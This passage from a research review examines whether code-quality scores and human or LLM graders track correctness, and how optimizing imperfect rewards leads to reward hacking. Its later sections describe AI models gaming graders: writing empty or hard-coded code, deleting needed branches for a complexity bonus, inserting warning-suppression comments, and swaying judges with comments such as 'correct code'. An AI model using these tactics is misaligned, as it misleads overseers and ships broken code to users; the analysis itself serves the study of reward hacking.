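A program can be simple because it leaves out something it needs, as the tidy leap-year function does. A model that can't solve a problem may write only the easy part, or hard-code a return value in place of the missing logic. Such a program has few lines for an analyzer to flag. Kadam cites a study in which effectively empty output scored 100 on the maintainability index and had no code smells.

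Huang and colleagues suggest that failing code may have been shorter in their data partly because some programs were unfinished. Their figures for one model, Mistral-Large, fit this explanation well. Excluding blank lines and comments, its programs for hard problems averaged 26 lines and the correct ones averaged 32, so the incorrect ones averaged fewer than 26.

Most of the other leading models show the opposite pattern. Huang and colleagues give figures for the best model from each of ten organizations, and for eight of them the correct programs for hard problems were shorter than average. Claude Opus 4's programs averaged 30 lines overall and 27 when correct. Correct programs are probably shorter because the hard problems that need the most code are also the hardest to solve.

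These figures are consistent with the finding that passing programs were longer across all 73 models. Passing programs came disproportionately from the better models, which tended to write longer code, just as most clean programs in the invented example came from model C. Weaker models may also leave more programs unfinished, as Mistral-Large seems to have done.

The task affects complexity too. Ghalandarian and colleagues compared the complexity of two models' solutions to the same tasks and found correlations between 0.63 and 0.69. Every model tends to write a complex solution to a problem that needs many branches. If models also fail more often on such problems, complex code will look error-prone even when a simpler program would have been no more likely to be correct.

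### Comparing only correct programs

Excluding programs that fail is one way to keep unfinished ones from getting good quality scores. When Huang and colleagues did this, the models' programs still differed in length, complexity and maintainability.

Some of the remaining differences have little to do with how the code works. On problems of medium difficulty, correct programs from OpenAI's o3 had an average maintainability index of 74, compared with 53 for DeepSeek-R1's. The programs were similar in length and complexity, but o3 wrote about seven lines of comments per program and DeepSeek-R1 wrote almost none. Radon, the tool that calculated the index, adds points for comments, unlike the version of the formula given earlier.

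Comparing only correct programs also introduces a new flaw, because each model is judged only on the problems it solved. *PreMaQ* (Wakamatsu, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving out failed programs raised DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's average maintainability index on LiveCodeBench from 60.9 to 69.7. The index of Qwen3.5-27B, a much better model, rose only from 54.4 to 55.6. The weaker model passed far fewer tests, so its correct programs probably mostly solved easy problems, which need little code. A fair comparison would use only problems that both models solved.

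### Dividing by length

Researchers often divide the number of warnings by the number of lines to allow for program length, which can reverse a result. Correct programs by Qwen3-235B averaged 5.2 Pylint warnings on easy problems and 13.9 on hard ones, but the rate per 100 lines was lower on hard problems (33.8, compared with 45.7 on easy ones).

Whether issues are counted per program or per 100 lines can also change which model looks better. On hard problems, correct programs from OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B had slightly more maintainability issues per program than correct programs from o3 (2.19 against 2.12), but fewer per 100 lines (4.68 against 5.91).

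Someone who has to clean up a program cares about the total number of warnings, while someone comparing coding habits may prefer the number per line. But the rate per line can favor long programs, because some warnings appear at most once per file. For example, Pylint reports a missing description at the top of a file once, whether the file has 10 lines or 100. A model could therefore lower its rate by writing more lines than it needs.

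That doesn't seem to explain Kadam's result. Of the four models with published program lengths, Claude Opus 5.5 was the strongest and wrote the shortest programs. It averaged 0.67 issues per program, about half as many as gpt-oss-120b. Because its programs were shorter, the gap between the two models is smaller in issues per line than in total issues.

### Whether correctness identifies the most maintainable code

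Wakamatsu and colleagues tested whether models with higher pass rates always write more maintainable code. If they did, a developer could choose a model by its pass rate and ignore quality scores. The study ran four models on 2,695 Python tasks from four benchmarks. It measured quality with the maintainability index and with a code smell score from 0 to 10, which is higher for code with fewer Pylint warnings per statement. The quality columns give the average for all programs, then for correct programs only.

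| Model | Share of tests passed | Maintainability index | Code smell score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.53 | 71.1 / 78.2 | 4.5 / 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.64 | 70.8 / 76.1 | 3.8 / 3.3 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.64 | 67.4 / 74.1 | 3.9 / 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.82 | 65.3 / 66.2 | 3.8 / 3.9 |

Of the four models, the one with the most correct code had the lowest maintainability index, and the one with the least correct code had the highest. This is the opposite of Kadam's result, though four models are too few to establish a trend. The index penalizes length, so the model with the most correct code may score badly mainly because it writes more code.

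The code smell score showed no clear pattern. Qwen3.5-27B had the best score of the four on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, another benchmark of short problems, but the worst on LiveCodeBench. To choose a model that writes code with few smells, a developer would have to know the kind of task.

Wakamatsu and colleagues also compared correct answers to the same task, so that differences in which tasks each model solved would not affect the comparison. For 56.9% of the tasks, at least two of the four models produced a correct program. On those tasks, the best and worst correct programs differed by an average of 2.83 points on the code smell score and 8.49 points on the maintainability index, so a developer still has a real choice among correct programs.

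The size of the gaps is harder to interpret. The best of several programs will always score at least as well as the worst, even if no model is consistently better. A single warning can also change the code smell score a lot in a short program. In a function with five statements, one style warning lowers the score by two points out of ten, so an average gap of 2.83 may amount to one or two minor warnings.

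*PreMaQ* mainly aimed to predict these scores before a model writes any code, using the model's internal activity as it reads the prompt. The predictions had average rank correlations of 0.57 with the code smell score and 0.65 with the maintainability index. Because they are made before any code exists, they can't depend on mistakes the model has already made in it. This fits the C# evidence that the task strongly influences how complex the code will be.

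### The correlation that matters in training

The correlation between model averages helps people choose a model, but someone training a single model needs to know how that model's own answers differ from one another.

Reinforcement learning and preference tuning typically compare answers to the same prompt. If one model wrote all the answers, they don't differ in model ability or task difficulty, so a quality score can help pick out the correct ones only if the cleaner answers to that prompt are more often correct.

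In the invented example, training could raise model A's share of clean programs from 20% to 80%, the same as model C's. If nothing else about the model changed, its programs would still pass only 30% of the time.

None of these studies reports the correlation within a single model and prompt. Researchers could calculate it from LiveCodeBench's public collection, which has ten answers from each model to each problem, though Huang and colleagues used only the first. The result would describe the model only as it was before any training to raise its quality scores.

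Kadam's comparison of ways to improve code gives some indirect evidence. Across the thirteen models, one fewer issue per thousand lines was associated with a pass rate about 6.5 percentage points higher. When the models revised their code in response to analyzer warnings, every model's issue count fell by more than half. If the pattern across models held within each model, pass rates should have risen by more than 80 points, but none changed by more than six.

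## What human and AI graders reward when they read code

In preference tuning, a grader chooses the better of two answers. A grader that runs tests can catch an error without understanding the code, but a person or LLM judge that only reads the code has to notice the error, and may also be influenced by names, comments and layout. Such a grader is useful for training only if its verdict depends much more on whether the code is correct than on how it looks.

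### Which answer developers prefer

*An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (Kabir, Hassan and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, with answers posted there. Thirty Java developers each judged ten pairs of answers without knowing which answer came from ChatGPT. They said whether each answer was correct, which was more readable and informative, and which they preferred.

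The developers preferred ChatGPT's answer in 203 of the 300 comparisons. Their preference correlated at 0.70 with readability and 0.73 with informativeness, but only 0.26 with the correctness of ChatGPT's answer and −0.27 with the correctness of the Stack Overflow answer. Kabir and colleagues conclude that the developers didn't base their choices on correctness. They suggest this may be because the answers were mostly correct, or differed little in correctness.

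The study's data support that explanation. A majority of raters judged 30 of the 32 ChatGPT answers correct and one incorrect, and no Stack Overflow answer had a majority calling it incorrect. The study therefore had hardly any pairs with one right and one wrong answer, so it can't show what developers do when the more readable answer is wrong.

The questions also favored readability, because developers compared the two answers directly for readability, as they did for preference, but judged the correctness of each answer separately. If both answers were correct, the correctness rating would be high whichever one the developer preferred.

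These correctness ratings are also developers' opinions, since nobody ran tests to check them. Developers were unsure about ChatGPT's answers less often than about the site's (40 ratings against 69), but they rated the two sets of answers incorrect about equally often (29 against 25). Kabir and colleagues think ChatGPT's clearer writing may have made the developers more certain. If so, readability affected the correctness ratings too.

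### Asking developers to find the correct program

Developers do much better when asked to find which of two programs is wrong. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, built 660 pairs from two benchmarks of short Python problems. Each pair had a correct solution written by a person and a model's solution that had failed the tests. Three developers judged each pair by majority vote, and some developers tested the code by hand.

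The developers scored 84.9%, compared with 68.9% for the best language model, Llama 3.1 405B. Small models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each undecided pair earned half a point. The published ranges imply that the developers chose the right program for about 75% of pairs, chose the wrong one for about 6%, and were undecided on about 19%. They were therefore right about 93% of the time when they made a choice. The same calculation gives about 70% for Llama.

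To reach this accuracy, the developers each spent an average of 6.8 minutes on a correctness task, whereas Kabir and colleagues' participants took three or four minutes to answer five questions about a pair. Across all kinds of task, three developers needed 23.4 minutes in total. Liu and colleagues put the cost at $6.10, based on California's minimum wage, compared with about a hundredth of that for Llama.

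The developers' advantage didn't extend to properties that are harder to check. They scored 74.9% at picking the faster program, below the best model's 81.2%. On security they scored only 59.7%, while several models scored above 95%. The developers' score was low mostly because they rated 74% of the pairs as equally secure. But a static analyzer supplied the security labels, so the security scores partly measure agreement with the analyzer.

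The correctness test may have been unfair to the AI graders, because people had written all the correct programs and AI models had written all the incorrect ones. A grader that rated AI-written code higher for its style would score lower on the test even if it were no worse at finding errors. The AI graders were also models from 2024, so the gap between people and the best current models is probably smaller or may have reversed.

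### Votes for models

There is far more data on which models people prefer than on why they prefer a particular answer. On the website LMArena, people vote between answers from two models, and the votes are used to rate each model. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the share of problems a model solved and how often its code followed an added instruction that a program could check, such as a limit on line length, a maximum number of branches per function or a required docstring format. They compared both measures with LMArena's coding ratings, which were based on over 800,000 votes.

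They combined the two measures as

score = α × (instruction following) + (1 − α) × (correctness)

and varied α from 0 to 1. The combined score matched people's ratings better than either measure alone. On practical programming tasks, the ordinary correlation was highest with 40% of the weight on instruction following, and the rank correlation with 70%. With rank correlation, instruction following alone beat correctness alone by more than 0.1 on these tasks, while correctness alone did better on contest problems.

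Since α could be 0 or 1, the best combination could not do worse than either measure alone on the same data. But Zhong and colleagues report that it did clearly better, so correctness and instruction following probably both help to predict the ratings. These are correlations across models, though, so general ability could again explain them. They don't show that a voter noticed the errors or the docstrings in a particular answer.

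Other votes have tracked correctness less closely. In Copilot Arena, programmers choose between two suggested pieces of code while they work. Zhong and colleagues note that the model rankings based on these choices correlate weakly or even negatively with scores on popular correctness benchmarks.

Asking for these properties can also reduce correctness. When Zhong and colleagues added five of the instructions to a practical task, the share of problems solved fell by about 6% on average when all five were in one prompt, and by about 9% when the model received them one at a time.

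### Preferences between programs that both work

For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs that differed in commenting, division into functions, readability or efficiency. The two programs in each pair were meant to be equally correct, so a preference between them should reflect other qualities. Three experts from a pool of 73 rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second).

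The experts agreed very little. Two ratings of the same pair of programs differed by 1.74 points on average, and by 1.93 when the programs differed in commenting. Two people choosing whole numbers from 0 to 5 at random would differ by 1.94 on average. An AI model trained on one expert's preferences about comments might therefore not satisfy another expert.

One published example shows how such ratings can miss an error. It pairs two programs that calculate Fibonacci numbers, one with few comments and the other with many. The version with few comments rejects negative inputs but crashes on an input of 0, and the other version is meant to behave identically. The experts rated the pair 5, 1 and 1. They were asked about comments, so they had no reason to consider the crash.

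Mokhova and colleagues also tested language models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked each model to choose first between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between two programs that matched them. The two choices agreed only 25% of the time for GPT-5-mini, 27% for Claude and 35% for Gemini, whereas random choices would agree 50% of the time. A model's stated preference may therefore be a poor guide to the code it will reward.

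The order of the programs also affected which one the models chose. When the researchers swapped the order, GPT-5-mini still chose the same program 63% of the time, Gemini 55% and Claude 35%. A judge that ignored the order would choose the same program close to 100% of the time.

Efficiency is less a matter of taste than commenting is, so a grader who judges it by how the code looks can be wrong. The researchers read 20 cases in which GPT-5-mini disagreed with at least one expert about efficiency. The model sometimes relied on comments or readability rather than efficiency, and in some cases it chose the slower program because it looked simpler.

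### Six edits that don't change what a program does

The most direct way to measure the influence of appearance is to change it and leave the program's behavior alone. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, did this with 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages: C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Each problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution by human programmers. The researchers removed all the comments and asked six LLM judges whether each program was correct. Then they made one of six edits and asked again:

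- add the comment "correct code"
- add a comment implying that an expert wrote the program
- add a comment implying that a beginner wrote it
- add comments that describe a different task
- replace the variable names with 24 random letters
- add a function that the program never uses

The table shows how often two of the judges were right about the Python programs.

| Edit | GPT-4o, right code | GPT-4o, wrong code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, right code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong code |
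|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% | 64.2% | 80.7% |
| "Correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% | 82.8% | 65.3% |
| Expert author | 84.6% | 60.8% | 63.2% | 81.3% |
| Beginner author | 79.6% | 71.0% | 53.2% | 86.8% |
| False description | 60.5% | 82.5% | 48.7% | 85.5% |
| Random names | 87.3% | 55.4% | 73.0% | 69.0% |
| Unused function | 77.7% | 67.2% | 60.7% | 80.2% |

Each percentage comes from about 200 programs, so differences of two or three points may be noise, but several effects are much larger and appear in several languages. In the four languages with detailed results, the comment "correct code" lowered Claude's accuracy on wrong programs by 15 to 19 points and Llama 3.1 70B's by 20 to 25. The false descriptions had the largest effect on GPT-4o, which rejected many more correct programs.

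The judges had reason to be somewhat suspicious of a false description, since a mismatch between comments and code can indicate a bug. But they also had the real task description and could have checked the code against it. A comment saying "correct code" gives no information about whether the code has a bug.

These effects may not show up in overall accuracy. Claude had been too strict, and the "correct code" comment made it more lenient toward every program. Its average accuracy on right and wrong Python programs rose from about 72% to 74%, even though the share of wrong programs it accepted rose from 19% to 35%.

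### The value of a comment and of a correct program

The table uses the same results to compare how much each judge rewards the comment and correctness. It gives the share of Python programs that each judge approved. The last column divides the increase in approval from adding the comment to wrong programs by the increase from replacing those programs with correct ones.

| Judge | Wrong code | Wrong code with comment | Right code | Comment's effect relative to correctness |
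|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% | 84.7% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 79.7% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% | 64.2% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 41.9% | 49.0% | 78% |

Correctness had the larger effect for all four judges, but for Llama, two words had more than three quarters of the effect of a correct solution.

Moon and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge to study names and length more closely. It graded programs more strictly when single random letters replaced the original variable names, and more leniently when the replacements had two or more random letters. The leniency grew with the length of the names. Long random names would make a program harder for people to follow, so the judge wasn't rewarding human readability.

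Adding one unused function had no consistent effect on the judge's verdicts, but adding several did. With eight, the programs were more than five times as long, and the judge accepted 89% of correct programs instead of 80% but rejected only 47% of wrong ones instead of 64%. Many complexity and maintainability scores would penalize the extra code. Kadam cites a similar difference between LLM judges, which prefer longer explanations of code, and developers, who prefer shorter ones.

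Moon and colleagues also told Gemini to write test cases before giving a verdict. With this prompt, the "correct code" comment lowered its accuracy on wrong programs by 6.7 points instead of 11.7. The comment's effect on correct programs hardly changed, and average accuracy on unedited programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. Only the prompt changed, so Gemini apparently had to predict the test results without running the tests. Adding a comment would not affect the results if the tests were run.

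Even ordinary comments can mislead a judge. Liu and colleagues trained small models to choose between programs without comments. When they left the comments in at test time, two of the models picked the correct program less often, falling from 63.0% to 59.1% and from 59.5% to 53.3%. Liu and colleagues suspect that good-looking comments make faulty code more convincing. Training on commented code helped one of the two models but made the other even worse.

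### Labels attached to an answer

Moon and colleagues' judges date from 2024 and early 2025. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested three others, the small open models Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and a GPT model from OpenAI. The judges chose between two answers, one that had passed its tests and one that had failed. The researchers added notes about the answers to the prompt without changing the answers. One note called the first answer "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and the second the original draft.

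On code-writing tasks, the judge Qwen3-4B chose the first answer 67.5% of the time when it was correct and 24.6% when it was wrong. The "refined" note raised these figures to 76.7% and 34.5%. Correctness therefore changed the rate by about 43 points, and the note changed it by about 10.

On the pairs that the benchmark rates as hard, the label made Qwen3-4B more likely to choose the first answer, but correctness did not. Without a label, the model chose the first answer 40% of the time when it was correct and 48% when it was wrong. With the label, it did so 55% and 62% of the time. The benchmark defines hard pairs as those that strong LLM judges tend to get wrong, so a weak result was likely. But 39% of the code-writing pairs are hard, and these are the cases in which a developer most needs a reliable grader.

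Some favorable-sounding notes backfired. Qwen3-4B chose an answer less often when the prompt said that 90% of developers had preferred the answer's style, or that the answer was extended and highly detailed. A judge can apparently favor longer code, as Gemini did, without favoring every answer described as long.

The notes also affected the GPT model. Its largest change came on a task in which it had to pick the correct one of two test cases. A note that the correct answer had "rich formatting and engaging trivia" lowered its accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%. For cost reasons, Zhao and colleagues tested the GPT model only with the correct answer in first place, and the notes described that answer. The result shows that the note made the model less likely to choose a correct answer, but not that praising a wrong answer would make the model choose it.

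The exact percentages for Qwen3-4B are uncertain. Zhao and colleagues say that a general-purpose Qwen configuration gave a verdict in the required format only about 44% of the time. The published accuracies are higher than that, so they probably exclude cases without a correctly formatted verdict, and the excluded cases may differ between prompts.

Together with Mokhova and colleagues' results, this shows that appearance, labels and order still affected some judges released in 2025. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Those models are better at finding errors, so appearance should affect their judgments less, but how much less is unknown.

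### LLM scores for readability

A judge that is unreliable about correctness might still score readability well. *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025) introduced CoReEval, a benchmark of readability scoring with over 1.4 million evaluations by ten models. *From Metrics to Models* (2026) gives the correlations with human ratings across its 656 pieces of code: 0.25 for Java, 0.02 for Python and 0.00 for CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors.

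Even the Java figure is low, since it means the models' scores explain about 6% of the variation in human ratings. Kadam reports that Scalabrino and colleagues' readability model reached 0.31.

Human raters also disagree with each other, as Buse and Weimer's students did, which limits how closely any judge's scores can correlate with theirs. That could explain a correlation well below 1, but it can't easily explain a correlation of almost 0 in Python unless the human ratings there were close to random.

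Prompts based on developers' criteria led AI judges to discuss the structure of Java tests in 94% of assessments, up from 15%, but also made their scores more variable. An AI judge can cover everything developers care about and still give different scores than they do.

Other studies report much higher agreement, partly because they measure something else. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) found that nine language models agreed 100% of the time with Scalabrino and colleagues' model on a set of unmodified classes, because all of the models labelled every class readable. The result therefore doesn't show that any of them could tell readable code from unreadable code.

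Two graders can agree on most programs even when their labels are unrelated. Suppose each grader picks five out of 100 programs at random to label unreadable and labels the rest readable. They will agree on about 90.5% of the programs on average, but the expected correlation between their labels is 0. Before using an LLM judge's readability scores as a reward, developers therefore need to know whether those scores correlate with people's ratings on code of varied quality.

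Kadam finds stronger evidence for using LLMs to judge correctness than to judge quality, and recommends checking LLM judgments of quality against human ones and controlling for length and presentation. Documentation is one thing to control for, because the language models in the study with 100% agreement gave their highest scores to two heavily documented classes.

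## What stronger selection does to an imperfect score

A weak link between a score and correctness slows improvement but doesn't by itself make code worse, even when selection is strong. Code gets worse only if there is another problem, such as the score giving its highest marks to broken programs.

### A weak link without harm

Suppose every answer a model writes has some underlying level of correctness, and works if that level is above a cutoff. Suppose also that these levels and the quality scores are jointly normal, meaning that both follow bell curves and a straight line describes the relationship between them, with correlation r. Best-of-n then raises the expected level of correctness, in standard deviations, by

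r × (expected maximum of n standard normal variables)

The second factor is how far above average the top score among n answers tends to be. For each standard deviation of score, correctness rises by r standard deviations. The table uses r = 0.2 and assumes that 60% of single answers work.

| Answers per problem | Rise in score | Rise in correctness | Chosen answers that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
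| 4 | 1.03 | 0.21 | 68% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.35 | 73% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 78% |

The score rises five times as much as correctness, so it overstates the improvement, but correctness never falls. The gains slow as selection gets stronger. Doubling the gain from selecting among 100 answers would take about two million answers per problem.

The score also tracks correctness less closely among the selected answers. In the top 1%, where the scores are nearly alike, the correlation with correctness is only about 0.06. A developer who checked the score only on selected answers might conclude that it was useless, even though selecting by it had helped.

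Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, give some evidence that r is positive for ordinary AI-written code. They ran the stronger HumanEval+ tests on solutions that had passed HumanEval's original tests. For every model, the solutions that failed the stronger tests did worse on measures such as naming style, comments and length limits. Hard problems might cause both more errors and worse style, though, so the correlation among answers to the same problem could be weaker.

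### When broken code gets the best scores

The normal model assumes that the relationship between score and correctness stays the same up to the highest scores. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives an exact formula for best-of-n without this assumption. As n grows, the chance that the chosen answer is correct approaches the share of correct answers among those with the highest possible score, regardless of how strongly score and correctness correlate across ordinary answers.

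Effectively empty code can have a perfect maintainability index and no code smells, so a quality score may well put it at the top. Suppose half of a model's answers are messy, with a score of 1, and 50% of these are correct. Another 49% are tidy, with a score of 2, and 70% of these are correct. The last 1% are empty functions, which score 3 and are always wrong. The correlation between score and correctness is 0.16, not far below the 0.2 in the harmless case. Iyengar's formula gives these results:

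| Answers per problem | Average score of chosen answer | Chosen answers that are empty | Chosen answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.51 | 1% | 59% |
| 4 | 1.98 | 4% | 66% |
| 16 | 2.15 | 15% | 60% |
| 100 | 2.63 | 63% | 26% |

Correctness peaks when selecting from four answers and collapses when selecting from more, while the score keeps rising. The correlation between score and correctness doesn't predict this collapse, because empty answers are too rare among ordinary answers to affect it much.

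This problem is easy to fix, since almost any test will reject an empty function. Without the empty functions, the share of correct choices would rise toward 70% and stay there. Tests help less when a program is only missing a rarely used branch.

### When a bonus competes with a test

Suppose a reward gives T points for passing the tests and a bonus of b for lower complexity. Deleting a branch that the program needs always earns the bonus, but it loses the T points only if a test covers that branch, which happens with probability q. On average, deletion pays if

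b > qT

With b = 0.05, q = 0.03 and T = 1, deleting the branch gains 0.05 and loses an average of 0.03. The wrong program therefore gets a higher average reward, even though passing the tests adds twenty times as much as the bonus. These numbers are realistic for the leap-year function, because four random test years expose a missing century rule about 3% of the time.

Testing seven random years would raise q to just over 0.05, enough that deletion would lower the expected reward. Testing the year 1900 would raise q to 1. Developers could also cut the bonus below 0.03, but that would weaken the incentive to write simpler code.

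A test gate helps less than one might expect. Under a gate, a program that fails also loses any other quality points it would have earned. If those are worth s, deletion pays when

b > q(T + s) / (1 − q)

With s = 0.5, the bonus needed to make deletion worthwhile rises only from 0.03 to about 0.046, still less than 0.05. The quality of the tests limits how well the gate works.

The incentive is also more consistent than the averages show. The tests for a given task are usually fixed, so deletion gains 0.05 every time on 97% of tasks and loses 0.95 on the other 3%. A model that could guess which branches the tests cover would gain even more by deleting only the others, but the people who use the code would still get wrong answers.

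The inequality applies only to branches the program needs. A model can also get the complexity bonus without breaking the program, for example by looking up the 97 leap-year remainders in a table. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model already writes some of the time, so a model that often omits special cases is probably more likely to learn to delete needed branches than one that already uses lookup tables.

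### Rare but enormous errors

Some graders are usually accurate but occasionally give a wildly high score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat a score as the sum of true quality and an error, and ask what happens as selection becomes extreme. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Their probability falls very fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly than any exponential curve in a heavy-tailed one.

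Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of quality and its tail is light enough, selecting for ever higher scores raises expected quality without limit. If the error has a much heavier tail than quality does, expected quality eventually falls back to its level before selection, because nearly all the highest scores then come from huge errors, which carry no information about quality.

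A faulty grading script could have the same effect. Suppose the script reads an LLM judge's rating out of 10 from its written reply, but for one answer in a thousand it picks up the wrong number, such as a line count of 400. Best-of-10 includes a misread answer only 1% of the time, but best-of-1,000 includes one 63% of the time, and the misread answer always wins. If the mistakes are random, that answer is no better than average. Capping ratings at 10 would nearly solve the problem, because a misread answer could then only tie with others. Kwa and colleagues also point out that a bounded reward prevents the collapse.

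Developers often also penalize a model for moving too far from the original. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty doesn't guarantee good results when the score's errors are heavy-tailed. A model could produce answers with enormous scores often enough to reach a very high average, but rarely enough to keep the penalty close to zero. Its other answers would be no better than before.

It's unclear how often this happens in practice. Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models on random text and on a language model's answers, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. A rubric score that runs from 0 to 1 can't have heavy tails, so this danger applies more to scores with no upper limit, such as a raw count of comments.

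Even when the error has light tails, strong selection can fail to improve quality if the error depends on quality. Applied to code, an example from Kwa and colleagues would be a judge that rates very good and very bad programs exactly right but is erratic about middling ones. The highest scores would then go to middling programs that the judge had greatly overrated, so extreme selection would produce average code.

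### Code unlike the code that was measured

Training can also lead a model to write code unlike anything in the sample where researchers measured the correlation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a similar problem in a traffic simulator where a program controlled a few of the cars. Average speed was a reasonable proxy for short commutes under normal driving. After being trained to maximize average speed, the program used its cars to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic sped up, but the cars stuck behind them never got anywhere. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the original correlation couldn't have revealed the problem.

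Static analyzers can be gamed in a similar way. Pylint lets a programmer turn off a warning by adding a special comment. If a model rarely writes such comments, the number of warnings may be some indication of how carefully it wrote the code. If training teaches the model to add them everywhere, the comments remove the warnings without fixing the bugs.

Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem because the original model wrote every candidate. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement that depends only on the improvement in the score, the correlation r, and how far the outputs have moved from the original ones, measured by the chi-squared divergence. This divergence grows quickly when answers that used to be rare become common. For best-of-n, it equals (n − 1)² / (2n − 1).

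If the scores are normally distributed but their relationship with correctness could have any shape, the bound shows how large r must be to rule out harm:

| Answers per problem | Correlation needed to rule out harm |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.93 |

A correlation of 0.2 isn't quite enough to guarantee a gain, even when choosing between only two answers. The steady gains in the harmless case therefore depend on the assumption of normality. This doesn't mean harm is likely, because the bound allows for the worst possible relationship.

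Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing a model for moving away from its original outputs, with a larger penalty when r is low. In their language-model experiment, a large reward model stood in for true quality and a smaller one supplied the training reward. Training without a penalty lowered the average true score from 16.4 to 9.2, while training with the best chi-squared penalty raised it slightly, to 16.9.

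### Fewer errors or better-hidden errors

Even when training makes errors rarer, it may make the remaining ones harder to notice. The share of outputs that are both wrong and approved is

error rate × false approval rate

Suppose training lowers the error rate from 40% to 35% but raises the false approval rate from 30% to 48%. The share of outputs that are wrong and approved then rises from 12% to 16.8%. At a 35% error rate, that share stays at or below 12% only if the false approval rate is no higher than about 34%.

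A developer who keeps asking for new answers until the grader approves one would also be worse off. If the grader approves 90% of correct answers both before and after training, the share of approved answers that are correct falls from 82% to 78%, even though the average answer has improved.

Drawing more answers doesn't stop the grader from approving wrong ones. Iyengar proves that, for a single task, extra attempts make the grader more likely to approve an answer, but the chance that the submitted answer is correct can't exceed the share of approved answers that are correct. Across many tasks, extra attempts can make approved answers less reliable, because the tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, with many wrong answers.

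Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect using HumanEval's original tests as the grader. They gave each correct solution a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong solution that passed the tests. Even if computing was free, the best number of attempts was often below 10. When the penalty was greater than 1, it was sometimes best not to use a weak model at all. Weaker models' passing solutions were also more likely to be wrong, so these models often couldn't match a single attempt by a strong model, even with extra attempts.

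Adding more graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of four kinds of program, and any one LLM judge approves them at these rates:

| Program | Chance that one judge approves |
|---|---|
| Tidy and right | 90% |
| Ugly and right | 30% |
| Tidy and wrong | 70% |
| Ugly and wrong | 10% |

One judge approves 60% of the right programs and 40% of the wrong ones, so 60% of approved programs are right. Because most judges lean towards approving tidy programs and rejecting ugly ones, a majority vote of a very large panel would approve every tidy program and reject every ugly one. Only 50% of the programs it approved would be right.

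Iyengar's general condition is that a majority vote makes approved answers less reliable if it multiplies false approvals by a larger factor than true ones. Real LLM judges met this condition on a set of math problems, where a third of the wrong answers each won approval from at least six of eight judges, but not on a set of science questions.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The general idea predates language models. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", as *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him. Keith Hoskin reworded the idea in 1996, and Marilyn Strathern popularized it a year later. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

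Goodhart's law predicts that quality-rubric scores will become less informative about correctness once developers train on them, but not that correctness will fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign version, in which the correlation between measure and goal fades but the goal keeps improving, as in the harmless case at the start of this section. A fading correlation between rubric scores and test results during training therefore doesn't prove that the code is getting worse. To find out, developers have to look at the test results themselves.

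Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example of the strong version, in which errors are heavy-tailed and large ones tend to occur when the goal is low. Selecting for the measure then drives the goal toward its minimum. A code grader would behave this way if it gave its most inflated scores to the programs that did the least.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, where optimizing an imperfect reward leads to poor results by the true one. A measure and a goal are "hackable" if the measure ranks one way of behaving above another and the goal ranks them the opposite way. If a model can adopt any mix of behaviors, every measure and goal are hackable unless the two rank all behaviors identically or one of them rates all behaviors the same.

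Their example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for cleaning two of the rooms is safe, but rewarding it only for the attic isn't, because a clean attic then scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen. In this setting, it's safe to leave things out of the reward only if together they matter no more than any single thing left in. A rubric that includes docstrings but not correctness doesn't meet this condition, because correctness matters more than docstrings.

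By this definition, practically every quality rubric is hackable. The two leap-year functions show this for a rubric that prefers the tidy one. But the definition requires only that a bad trade exist, regardless of whether training will find it or how much damage it would do. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative for this reason.

### Over-optimization curves

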